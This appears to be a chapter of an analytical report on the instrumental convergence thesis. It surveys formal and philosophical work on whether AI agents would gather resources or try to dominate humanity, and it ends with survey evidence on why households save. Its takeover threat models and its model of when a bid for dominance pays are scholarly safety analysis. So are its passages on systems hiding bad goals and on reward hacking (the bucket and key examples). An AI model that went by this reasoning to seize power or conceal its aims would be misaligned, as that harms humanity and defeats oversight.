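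A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that may need resources at the start but eventually returns at least as many as it uses, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent needs nothing at the start, the lunch is free. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that when an agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy, some optimal strategy gathers resources from that region. This shows only that gathering is hard to rule out. They also proved a stronger result. If the resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes some action that produces resources in the region the agent is indifferent to.

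The agent may also care about the region a little. Let $u$ be the best it can do elsewhere without the region's resources, $u'$ what it can achieve elsewhere with them, and $\Delta$ the largest difference that the region's final state can make to it. The agent is certain to exploit the region if

$$u' > u+\Delta$$

So caring about the people who live somewhere protects them only if the agent cares enough. The chess robot likewise weighed breaking in against its dislike of theft, but here the comparison covers any series of actions that the model allows.

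To illustrate the result, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can permanently destroy a bit by burning it, which yields a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In a small example invented for this report, the agent cares about a region of four 0s and is indifferent to a second region of four bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two of the bits it cares about to flip the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it ends up with four. An agent that placed a value of 3 on keeping the second region unchanged would leave it alone, because two 1s plus 3 is more than four.

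A usual Bit Universe agent that did care about the second region would also interfere with it, turning some bits into 1s and burning almost everything else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people shouldn't expect a powerful maximiser to spare their region just because it cares what happens there, since it may want the region in a state that is useless to them.

Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that such an agent would ignore humanity. Waser and Hall expected it to cooperate, because trade is also useful for many goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that richer resources elsewhere are no reason to leave the ones here alone. The agent can take both unless taking Earth's would use more resources than it yields, and they think that unlikely, since an average square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day. They concede more to Waser and Hall.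 Their agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would, and they call trade a reasonable expectation while the machine isn't much stronger than all of humanity together.

How much this proves about taking from others depends on how the model represents them. In the model, others have no goals or strategies of their own, and the agent can predict how each region will respond to its actions there. Regions also affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so the inhabitants of a plundered region could destroy what the agent brings there but couldn't attack it in another region. People are restrained from taking by concern for others and by the likelihood of being stopped. The agent's indifference removes the first restraint, and the model's assumptions remove the second unless resistance is strong enough that taking the resources uses up more than it gains.

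The agent's utility also depends only on the final state, so a detour through another region doesn't lower it, however long the detour takes. Someone who wants a quart of milk as soon as possible would decide differently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone already persuaded by Omohundro. They contribute a precise list of conditions under which an indifferent agent takes resources, and real situations may fail to meet several of them.

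### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether rationality alone makes an agent with random desires, whom he calls Sia, more likely to gather resources. Her desires are random in that we have no reason to expect any one outcome to satisfy her more than another. Her satisfaction with each outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and we can't infer how much one outcome would satisfy her from how much others would.

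Gallow proved that in any one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer act $A$ to act $B$ as to prefer $B$ to $A$. This holds even if $A$ is buying a power station and $B$ is giving one away.

With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to come out on top. Under the further assumption that her desires follow a normal distribution, Gallow found that Sia leans towards acts whose results are more certain. If $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$, our uncertainty about how much Sia will like the act is proportional to

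$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

An act with a certain result scores 1, while a coin toss between two results scores about 0.71, because Sia's feelings about the two partly average out. An act with a certain result is therefore more often extremely good or extremely bad by her lights, and since the best act on a menu is usually an extreme one, it is also more often the best. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance than other acts do. Improving her own mind may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. The bias towards acts with certain results is also slight enough that any act could realistically be the best. In a decision between $n$ acts, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being the best, or 12.5 per cent with four acts.

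When decisions come in several stages, the bias is closer to what the thesis predicts. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, she takes the first only if she likes it best, so she waits nine times out of ten. Gallow accepts that she leans towards choices that allow more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues found. He also finds that, at least in simple cases, she is more likely than not to keep her present desires when she could change them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

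An agent can favour options that allow more later choices without favouring resources or even survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play. The example is contrived, but it shows that an option can allow more choices without guaranteeing them. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

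Gallow anticipates the reply, suggested by Bostrom's remarks about mature technology, that gathering resources would cost a superintelligence very little. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that Sia's costs are low has assumed something about her desires. That is a fair point about random desires. But if we know an agent wants chess wins, we can work out how many wins it would give up to gather resources.

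When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online for comment, one reader objected that his models contained no actions like gaining resources or improving technology. The reader expected that in a world lasting a million time steps, most agents with random goals would take such actions early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but also leave more to chance. These differences create opposing biases, and he had no idea which would be stronger in the reader's scenario.

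The reader then objected that Gallow's equal odds apply to a comparison of two complete plans, whereas the thesis is about first steps. A plan that starts by improving technology may be no more likely to suit Sia than one particular rival, yet most of the plans that would suit her best may start that way. The game with ten prizes has this structure. Taking the first prize is as likely to be better than waiting for the seventh as it is to be worse, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

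To set both of Gallow's biases aside, the reader also proposed a version without chance in which better technology makes each available action stronger without adding new ones. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent wants to end up at a particular point on a line, somewhere within a distance of 1 to its left or right. It has ten turns and can move up to 0.01 in each, or it can spend the first turn on a tool that lets it move up to 0.1 in each of the other nine. It can reach any point within 0.1 of its start without the tool and any point within 0.9 with it. If all target points are equally likely, 90 per cent of agents do better to get the tool first, and the other 10 per cent lose nothing by it.

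The results differ because the agents' random desires are about different things. The agents on the line care only where they end up. Gallow lets Sia also care about the route, so reaching a point with the tool and reaching it without the tool are different outcomes, and she may love one and hate the other. He defends this by arguing that real agents face decisions in full detail. An agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation, and nobody should rule that out in advance.

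One shouldn't rule it out, but it would be strange to treat such preferences as completely independent of one another. An agent whose desires varied at random with every detail of every route would hardly seem to have a goal. The painter wants finished canvases, and she cares much less whether her rent came from savings or from teaching. For agents with goals like hers, the reader's objection is sound, and many first steps that add to an agent's abilities will be convergent when the agent gives up little to take them. But this conclusion depends on the agent desiring ends much more than means. Gallow set out to show that instrumental rationality alone does not establish the thesis, and he seems to be right.

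### Whether the thesis is trivial

Gallow also thinks that some definitions of power make the thesis true but empty. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, it is useful by definition. The ability to dance the Macarena without drawbacks is useful too, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will spend their time dancing. Defining power as having more options avoids the emptiness, but then power isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and having more than your neighbours may make them resent you. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning also requires an account of what it is to promote a goal.

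The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offered definitions meant to be general without being empty. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that leads to final outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the list of these probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that nothing we know about its goals distinguishes one outcome from another or rules out any utility function. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't need to assume that the agent's attitudes to different outcomes are independent.

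He then proved five propositions. According to Proposition 1, if one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more. If the extra lottery is of no use to the agent, the two positions tie and it picks between them at random, so it may still choose the one with fewer. The painter would be in this situation if she could learn French overnight, because she would keep all her existing options and could also work in Paris.

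Proposition 2 concerns a position that lets the agent take any lottery it could have had before and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers any outcome to another can use this to make the outcome it prefers more likely, so it chooses this position with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing capacity may have roughly this effect, because they make an agent somewhat more effective at whatever it tries.

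Tarsney accepts that these results are elementary, but he denies that they are uninteresting. They imply that an agent may pay for power or run risks to get it. Suppose a stronger position is worth $u_1$ to the agent, its present position $u_0$, and failure $u_-$. It will try for the stronger position if the probability of failure is below

$$\frac{u_1-u_0}{u_1-u_-}$$

Suppose a hundred options are worth 0.99 to an agent, ten are worth 0.91, one is worth 0.50, and failure is worth 0. If the agent already had ten options, it would accept a risk of failure of up to about 8 per cent to get a hundred. If it had only one, it would accept a risk of up to about 45 per cent to get ten. An agent that already has several options therefore has much less reason to gamble for more.

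The definitions also cover several of the usual instrumental goals. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could usually get much the same one by doing nothing, so surviving gives an agent at least as much power as dying does. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous, because assuming that they help with every end takes some idealisation.

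A more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. The painter who trains as a teacher loses a year of painting, so neither choice gives her every possibility the other does. If outcomes are as detailed as Gallow wants, and include the route taken to reach them, Proposition 1 never applies to a choice between two routes.

Tarsney therefore tried a looser comparison, in which one position is more powerful if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's. By Proposition 3, a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, but not always more likely. Suppose one branch gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second branch has more options, but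 the extra one only helps agents that prefer Y to X, and they would have chosen that branch anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either branch. By Proposition 4, a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position when the copy lies well inside the larger set of lotteries, with room to improve on it in every direction.

### When options cannot be ranked

Tarsney proved in Proposition 5 that no definition of power that ranks every possible position can guarantee that a random agent will tend to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four outcomes, the agent can either remove one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the agent's expected utility for each choice.

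| Agent | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Demanding: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants to rule out the one bad result, and the demanding agent wants a better chance of the one good result. Neither kind of influence counts as more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices. If the four utilities are independent uniform draws, exactly half of all agents will rule out an outcome and half will make one more likely. This is also why the value Turner and colleagues calculate for power has to change with the distribution of goals.

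Knowing that an agent is clever doesn't help either. To predict whether it will spend its efforts on insurance or on a long shot, we have to know something about what it wants, as with the diner and the patient. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is convergent has some truth but may be of little use for prediction in practice. He expects it to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain nearly absolute power, and he leaves open when one agent's power comes at another's expense.

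He also considers agents that object to seeking power in itself. If we know nothing about an agent, he argues, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than an attraction to power, so the general tendency towards power may remain. But an aversion could be strong enough to outweigh any gain, so we could not be certain that an agent would take any particular step towards power, even if it stood to benefit. A calculation that assumes complete ignorance of people's desires also leaves out the good deal we know about them.

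## When gathering resources turns into dominating others

Most people are glad to take a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Money and power would be useful to nearly all of them, so usefulness can't explain why they stop where they do. Thorstad uses these cases to divide the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength.

"Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its power. The argument for catastrophe requires this third claim, which is the strongest. In his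 definition, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad notes that many later writers state only Goal Realization and assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

Thorstad's pursuit of a salary fits Goal Pursuit, since he wants the money for what it will help him do. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it. The stolen money would be just as useful, but he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, whereas a real agent has several. A plan that serves one of them very well may wreck the others. To predict whether an agent will pursue something useful, one has to know what else it cares about and how much.

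Whether an agent would try to rule the world also depends on how much it wants. A bank robber who feels no guilt might still stop after two robberies. Even someone without scruples needs a reason to want the whole planet rather than a comfortable life. An argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore has to show that agents want so much, and mind the harm so little, that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get what they want.

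The bank robbery is a clearer example than taking over the world because Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with it, so only his scruples hold him back. Nobody has been offered the whole world with the same guarantee of success, so we can't count how many people would decline. In ordinary life, people with a distaste for ruling would almost certainly fail to take over the world anyway, so it is hard to tell which of the two stops them.

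He may also be asking for more than the argument for catastrophe needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's premise is only that some faulty systems will seek power over humans. If each of 100 independently built systems had a 1 per cent chance of wanting dominance, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent. A society can absorb the losses from a few bank robbers, but it might never recover from one successful seizure of power. Still, a system that wanted dominance would be far from achieving it, especially if the other systems helped to stop it.

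### The attraction of absolute power

Tarsney, responding partly to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, identified a condition under which the thesis predicts much more. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can pick its favourite outcome, so no expected-utility maximiser could do better in any other position, whatever its goals.

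This avoids the difficulty that limited Tarsney's other results. An easily pleased agent and a demanding one may disagree about which partial kind of influence is better, but absolute power includes every kind. Tarsney concedes that absolute power is an idealisation and perhaps impossible, but near-absolute power is nearly as good. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, an agent that can bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability can achieve an expected value of at least 0.99.

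Tarsney concludes that absolute or near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers that have a good chance of getting it. The exceptions are agents whose prospects are already very good without it, and cases where seeking power has very large downsides. If future AI systems instead operate in a world of many rivals, much like ours, even the strongest of them will have no real prospect of anything like absolute power. Seeking more power would bring great risks and rule out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. In that world, he says, the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

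On Tarsney's account, people's lack of interest in ruling the world is little evidence for or against the thesis, because they live among many rivals. Tarsney and Thorstad also disagree less than they seem to. Tarsney shows that absolute power is an attractive position to be in, while Thorstad objects that agents may refuse to do what it takes to get there. Tarsney doesn't claim that AI systems will have random goals, and he says it is unclear whether giving them acceptable ones will be difficult. But he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

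### Pizza and rivalry

Several people can have absolute power at once without any of them having dominance. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them proposed something else, the rest would go along with it. Each friend can therefore get any pizza by proposing it. None of them has dominance, because the others could refuse at any time but choose not to.

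Suppose instead that one friend wants ham, another wants no meat, and neither will give way. The first can be sure of getting ham only if the second can't prevent it. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, so an agent that seeks it will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when this happens and to what extent.

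Whether gathering resources turns into dominating others depends partly on how much each agent wants. The friends could order a pizza with ham on one half. This compromise works if the ham lover can only eat half a pizza anyway, but not if she wants ham on every slice in the restaurant. The friends disagree about toppings in both cases, but the disagreement becomes a struggle for control only when she wants too much for a compromise to satisfy her.

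The ambiguity of "power" also affects the argument for catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Bales pointed out in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that AI systems could gain power to do things without people losing any. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich, and her patients gain years to pursue their own plans.

Bales then gives two reasons why an agent that wants only the power to do things might also come to want power over people. People can do useful work for it, and they can threaten it by switching it off or building a competitor.

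Even power over people doesn't always harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. This category covers more than dominance, since a blackmailer can have illegitimate power over someone and still end up in prison.

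### A model of when dominance pays

Tarsney thought it would be especially interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Nobody has the facts about future systems needed for a real answer, but a small model with invented numbers shows which facts matter.

Let the best outcome an agent could possibly get be worth 1. By lawful means it can reach a share $v$ of that. It could instead make a bid for dominance, which succeeds with probability $p$. Success gives it 1 and failure gives it 0. The agent may also dislike the means, such as deceiving or killing people, and $c$ measures how much, on the same scale. The bid is then worth

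$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0-c=p-c$$

so it pays only if

$$p-c>v$$

The table shows how much better or worse off the agent would be if it made the bid. An agent with $v=0.95$ is easily satisfied and already has nearly everything it wants. An agent with $v=0.01$ always wants more, and lawful means give it only a hundredth of what it could use.

| Chance of success $p$ | $v=0.95$, $c=0$ | $v=0.95$, $c=0.1$ | $v=0.01$, $c=0$ | $v=0.01$, $c=0.1$ | $v=0.01$, $c=0.5$ |
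|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.949 | −1.049 | −0.009 | −0.109 | −0.509 |
| 0.20 | −0.75 | −0.85 | +0.19 | +0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.60 | −0.35 | −0.45 | +0.59 | +0.49 | +0.09 |
| 0.99 | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.98 | +0.88 | +0.48 |

When the chance of success is one in a thousand, every agent in the table obeys the law, so an observer couldn't tell the contented agent from the ravenous one by their behaviour. Without scruples, though, the ravenous agent will make a bid if its chance of success is above 1 per cent, while the contented agent needs a chance above 95 per cent. A mild dislike of the means is enough to restrain the contented agent, since any $c$ of 0.05 or more makes the bid a loss even if it can't fail. The same dislike hardly affects the ravenous agent.

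Two agents can have the same possessions and very different values of $v$. Suppose a rich family controls a millionth of the world's resources. If its satisfaction grows in proportion to what it owns, $v$ is one in a million, and if it has no scruples, it should gamble everything on any chance greater than that of owning the world. Suppose instead that its satisfaction from a share $x$ of the world's resources is $x/(x+h)$, which levels off as $x$ grows, and that $h$ is a hundred-millionth. The family then already has about 99 per cent of the satisfaction that the whole world could give it, so it would be foolish to risk that for the remaining 1 per cent.

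The model assumes that a failed bid leaves the agent with 0. If failure instead left the contented agent with 0.90, and it had no scruples, it would try at any chance of success above one half. The model also assigns a high value to success, but someone who wants friends who like her freely, or Tarsney's quiet private life, may get less from ruling the world than she has now. If success is worth only 0.80 to her and her life is already worth 0.95, she has no reason to try at any odds.

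Shulman's response to Omohundro relies on a comparison like this one. He argued that the drives are less threatening in AI systems that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. Such systems are less likely to win, which also gives them less motive to fight.

The second effect can be large. Suppose an AI system has $v=0.4$ and no scruples. If its chance of success is 60 per cent, it makes the attempt, and humanity has a 60 per cent chance of losing. If better defences cut the system's chance of success to 30 per cent, the danger falls to zero rather than by half, because the attempt is no longer worth making.

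Shulman proposed two ways to reduce the risk if nobody can build reliably safe systems, and both raise $v$. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. For example, promising the ravenous agent 30 per cent of what it could use would raise the odds it requires from just over 1 per cent to just over 30. The agent would have to believe the promise, and people would have to have enough resources to keep it.

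### Why people hold back

The model covers the usual explanations of human restraint. Poor odds mean a low $p$, satisfied wants mean a high $v$, and moral aversion means a high $c$. Gains from trade also raise $v$, because trade is one of the best lawful ways to get things. Most people have all of these restraints at once, and any one would probably be enough to hold most of those people back. This makes human restraint very dependable but hard to learn from. From surveys that ask people whether they would like to rule, we can learn something about their wants and scruples, but almost nothing about what they would do with better odds.

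Even if nobody had scruples, poor odds would deter nearly everyone from trying to dominate others. Someone who wants to conquer a country needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse or inform the police. An AI system that people can easily switch off faces similarly poor odds. Bales expects people to use whatever AI systems they still control to retaliate against a system that uses force. If there were several powerful systems, people might also ally with some of them against the others.

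Bales also gives reasons to expect the odds to change. AI systems may become more capable than people at many important tasks, and more numerous. People may also give them control of important military and economic systems because they are useful there. An AI that can run these systems itself doesn't need soldiers who might refuse. Nobody knows how far this will go, but growing capability removes poor odds more directly than it removes the other three restraints.

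Satisfied wants are a more reliable restraint than weakness, because they can still restrain an agent that becomes powerful. A person who has a home, a family and interesting work may have little use for a continent's resources. Whether an AI system would be similar depends on what Bales calls the scope of its goals. He contrasts a system that aims to give advice on a particular trade within the next minute with one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means. Only the second would always have a use for more resources. Bales thinks that which kind of goal AI systems will develop is an open empirical question. He guesses that they won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions.

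Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite. On their book's companion site, they imagine a superintelligence that cares about many strange things, perhaps millions, and argue that it would want to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none. Having the universe to itself would leave it more resources for any preferences that have no upper limit. They say nobody would have to program this desire into it.

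The strength of this argument depends on how much weight the open-ended preferences carry. Suppose an agent can fully satisfy 95 per cent of what it values by lawful means, and the other 5 per cent is a wish for as many paperclips as possible. Its $v$ is then just above 0.95. Without scruples, it would still try to seize everything if success were practically certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but it would be very cautious at any lower odds, the situation Shulman had in mind. If most of its wants were open-ended, its $v$ would be close to zero, and a small chance of success would be enough for it to try.

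Modest goals are also a limited safeguard. Bales notes that if seizing control were easy enough, systems with narrow goals might join a coalition to do it because that was the easiest way for each to get the little it wanted. A great many modest systems could also collectively strip people of resources. And $v$ measures what an agent expects to get if it behaves, so a system with a small goal may have a $v$ close to zero if it expects its developers to switch it off before it finishes. Russell's coffee robot could therefore count as ravenous despite its modest goal.

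Thorstad's bank example isolates moral aversion as the restraint. He accepts that AI systems will often have somewhat faulty goals, but nobody need fear an AI whose fault is valuing human tea-drinking slightly too much. He says a catastrophe requires a much worse fault. An agent might care far too little about people losing their power, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that the goal outweighs its concern for people, which he calls rapid swamping.

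In the model, both faults make $c$ small. Suppose an agent minds taking power by force as much as it would mind losing 50 units of whatever it values. If the best possible outcome is worth 100 units, $c$ is 0.5, a serious obstacle. If the best outcome is worth 10,000 units, the same dislike makes $c$ only 0.005. A real but limited concern for people can therefore stop restraining an agent with open-ended goals as its opportunities expand. Thorstad's own scruples seem to work differently. He admits to compromising them sometimes but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain, so their weight presumably grows with the harm he would do.

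Researchers have seen training produce unintended behaviour in simple systems. Thorstad cites an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such examples about systems trained on nearly all human knowledge, which understand perfectly well what people mean by an instruction.

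To illustrate this, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, a plan Russell had imagined such a system adopting. GPT-4o replied that it would not, and that its purpose would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

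The answer is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but much weaker evidence that the objection would restrain a system with real power, because the model gave up nothing by refusing in a conversation. A system that knew which answer people wanted and didn't care about tumours could have given the same reply. Thorstad himself mentions this problem as one reason bad goals may be hard to detect. He is more convincing when he says that no known case of a goal going wrong in training is nearly as severe as a catastrophe would require. But a system too weak to act on such a goal may have reason to hide it, which would make the lack of severe cases less reassuring.

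A system could also hold back without sharing human feelings. Bales mentions that training might give AI systems firm restrictions on the means they use, somewhat like the rule-based prohibitions that many people accept. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the worry that modern training produces a messy mix of inhuman drives, which lead to good behaviour in training but disaster in a more powerful system. The essay grants that the worry has force but treats it as less serious than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. This fits the model, because a system with a middling chance of success needs only a moderate aversion to abstain, and it doesn't much matter whether that aversion resembles human sympathy.

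Gains from trade restrain even people who are greedy and don't mind hurting others. Someone who pays a shopkeeper for bread can keep buying it, whereas someone who robs the shop gets bread for one day and ends up with a police record. Bales makes the same point about countries, which often do better by buying what others produce than by fighting for it. He cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, though trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. This complicates the hope that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Competition may lower each system's odds of dominance, but it may also make each system less dependent on people.

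Trade protects people only while they have something to sell or can harm an attacker. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone", in which an AI system is strong enough to control people but still benefits from their work or has reason to fear them. A weaker system can't control people, and a stronger one gains little by doing so, because it does everything better itself and they can't threaten it. Some systems might never be in the zone, and others might pass through it quickly and then have little reason to control people. Within the zone, people still have bargaining power, and trading with them may work better than force. Critics of international trade institutions would add that trade can also be a way to control the weaker party.

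A system that no longer needs people has no reason to give them orders, but it may still have reason to take their land. Bales thinks that a system with sufficiently open-ended goals could take so many resources that people couldn't build decent lives, even if it never tried to control them. He finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong given Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions about capability and insatiable goals, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

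He also describes a milder outcome, in which an AI system takes most of the galaxy and leaves Earth to us. It might spare Earth because it cared a little about people, or because their weapons were too destructive for Earth to be worth fighting over. People could then go on living well and governing themselves, but they would have no say in what happened in the part the AI took. Bales leaves it partly open whether that would count as losing our power.

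## What saving, schooling and networking show

People's reluctance to rule is hard to interpret, because nearly all of them would fail if they tried. Saving is easier to interpret, because anyone with a little spare income can do it and hardly anyone will try to stop them. Much the same goes for taking a course or getting to know people in other companies. If people gather resources because resources help with whatever else they want, the evidence should be easy to find in how they save, study and network.

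But many explanations predict that people will save, and an observation supports one explanation over another only if it was likelier under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation if the thesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true, and it tells us how far to shift the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{thesis}\mid E)}{P(\text{rival}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{thesis})}{P(\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{thesis})}{P(E\mid\text{rival})}$$

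Suppose, with invented numbers, that widespread saving has a probability of 0.95 under the thesis and 0.90 under the rival. The ratio is about 1.06, so someone evenly divided between the two would become 51.4 per cent confident in the thesis. Now suppose a more specific pattern has a probability of 0.8 under the thesis and 0.2 under the rival. The ratio is 4, and confidence in the thesis would rise from 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

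About 26 independent observations of the weak kind would provide as much evidence as one of the strong kind. A million more savers wouldn't provide 26 independent observations, because the same cause may have led them all to save.

### What would set a means apart

Pinker's suggestion that evolution gave people a desire to amass resources is one rival explanation. Social norms are another, since children of thrifty parents may copy them, and a teenager whose friends all go to university may go without asking what a degree is for. Institutions can also account for much of this behaviour. The law keeps children in school, and some employers enrol staff in pension plans unless they object.

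If people accumulate resources only as a means, people with different aims should all do it, and they should stop when more would be of no use to them. They should also end up with more when resources become easier to acquire, provided they still have a use for them. The table compares these predictions with what we would expect from the rival explanations in their simplest forms.

| Why people accumulate | Among people with different aims | When more would be of no use | When acquiring gets cheaper |
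|---|---|---|---|
| It serves their other goals | Common, for different purposes | They stop | They acquire more |
| They inherited a want for wealth | Common, whatever the purpose | They carry on | They acquire more |
| Social norms | Common where the norm is strong | They carry on while the norm lasts | Little change |
| Institutions | Common where a scheme requires it | They carry on until the scheme releases them | Little change unless the scheme changes |

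Only the middle column clearly distinguishes the thesis from an inherited want. Even that column should be read with care, because an inherited want can have a limit. People stop eating when they are full, but that doesn't show that they eat only as a means to other goals. The best evidence for the thesis would be that people stop accumulating money at different points depending on what they need it for.

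### Why households save

The European Central Bank asks households in its Household Finance and Consumption Survey why they are saving. Horioka and Ventura (2025), in *An Innovative Method for Imputing Household Saving for Individual Motives*, analysed 27,681 saving households in 20 European countries, using data mostly from 2017. Households could name several motives. The most common was preparing for unexpected events, named by 62.5 per cent, followed by old age at 48.1 per cent. Travel or holidays were named by 26.1 per cent, supporting children and grandchildren by 24.9 per cent, and leaving a bequest by 12.7 per cent.

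These percentages don't reveal how much money goes to each purpose. To estimate that, Horioka and Ventura calculated how much more financial wealth, relative to income, a household had if it named a given motive. They adjusted for differences in age, schooling, household size, marital status, home ownership and country. If $p_i$ is the proportion of households naming motive $i$ and $b_i$ is the estimated difference in the logarithm of the wealth-to-income ratio, the motive's share of wealth is

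$$S_i=\frac{p_i b_i}{\sum_j p_j b_j}$$

For retirement, $p$ is 0.481 and $b$ is 0.420, and their product, about 0.20, is half the total for all eleven motives. Saving for unexpected events accounts for only 7.9 per cent of wealth, although more households name it than any other motive, because replacing a broken boiler takes much less money than living for twenty years without a salary. Bequests and support for children together account for about a fifth.

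The shares are rough. In the 2021 wave of the survey, the estimate for retirement was above 80 per cent. When Horioka and Ventura measured the growth in financial assets over three years instead of total wealth, retirement and unexpected events were almost level, at 31.5 and 30.4 per cent. But providing for retirement and for unexpected events is important on either measure, and both are uses for money.

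Americans give similar answers in the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve runs every three years. According to Statista's *Drivers for saving among families in the United States* (2023), the most common reason in 2022 was to have money readily available, and only 1.5 per cent of families had no particular reason. That share never rose above 1.3 per cent between 1998 and 2007, according to Syracuse University's *Why We're Saving*.

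The order of the reasons for saving has also changed, which makes sense if saving is a means. In 2007, slightly more American families named retirement than a rainy-day fund, by 33.9 to 32 per cent. In the survey that the Federal Reserve published in June 2012, after the financial crisis, a rainy-day fund led by 35.2 to 30.1 per cent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How Much Money Should You Save for a Rainy Day* (2012). The change is small, though, and the two reasons had alternated in first place since 1989, according to NerdWallet's *More Americans Are Saving Than Ever Before, Though in Unequal Amounts*.

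All this passes the first test, but less convincingly than the variety of answers suggests. Someone who just likes having money can still tell an interviewer that it is for retirement, because that sounds more sensible. Many participants in online discussions held by The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) considered financial security more important than building wealth, and they most often connected both with a better life for their families and a comfortable retirement. This is somewhat reassuring, since people who wanted wealth for its own sake would have less reason to rank security above it.

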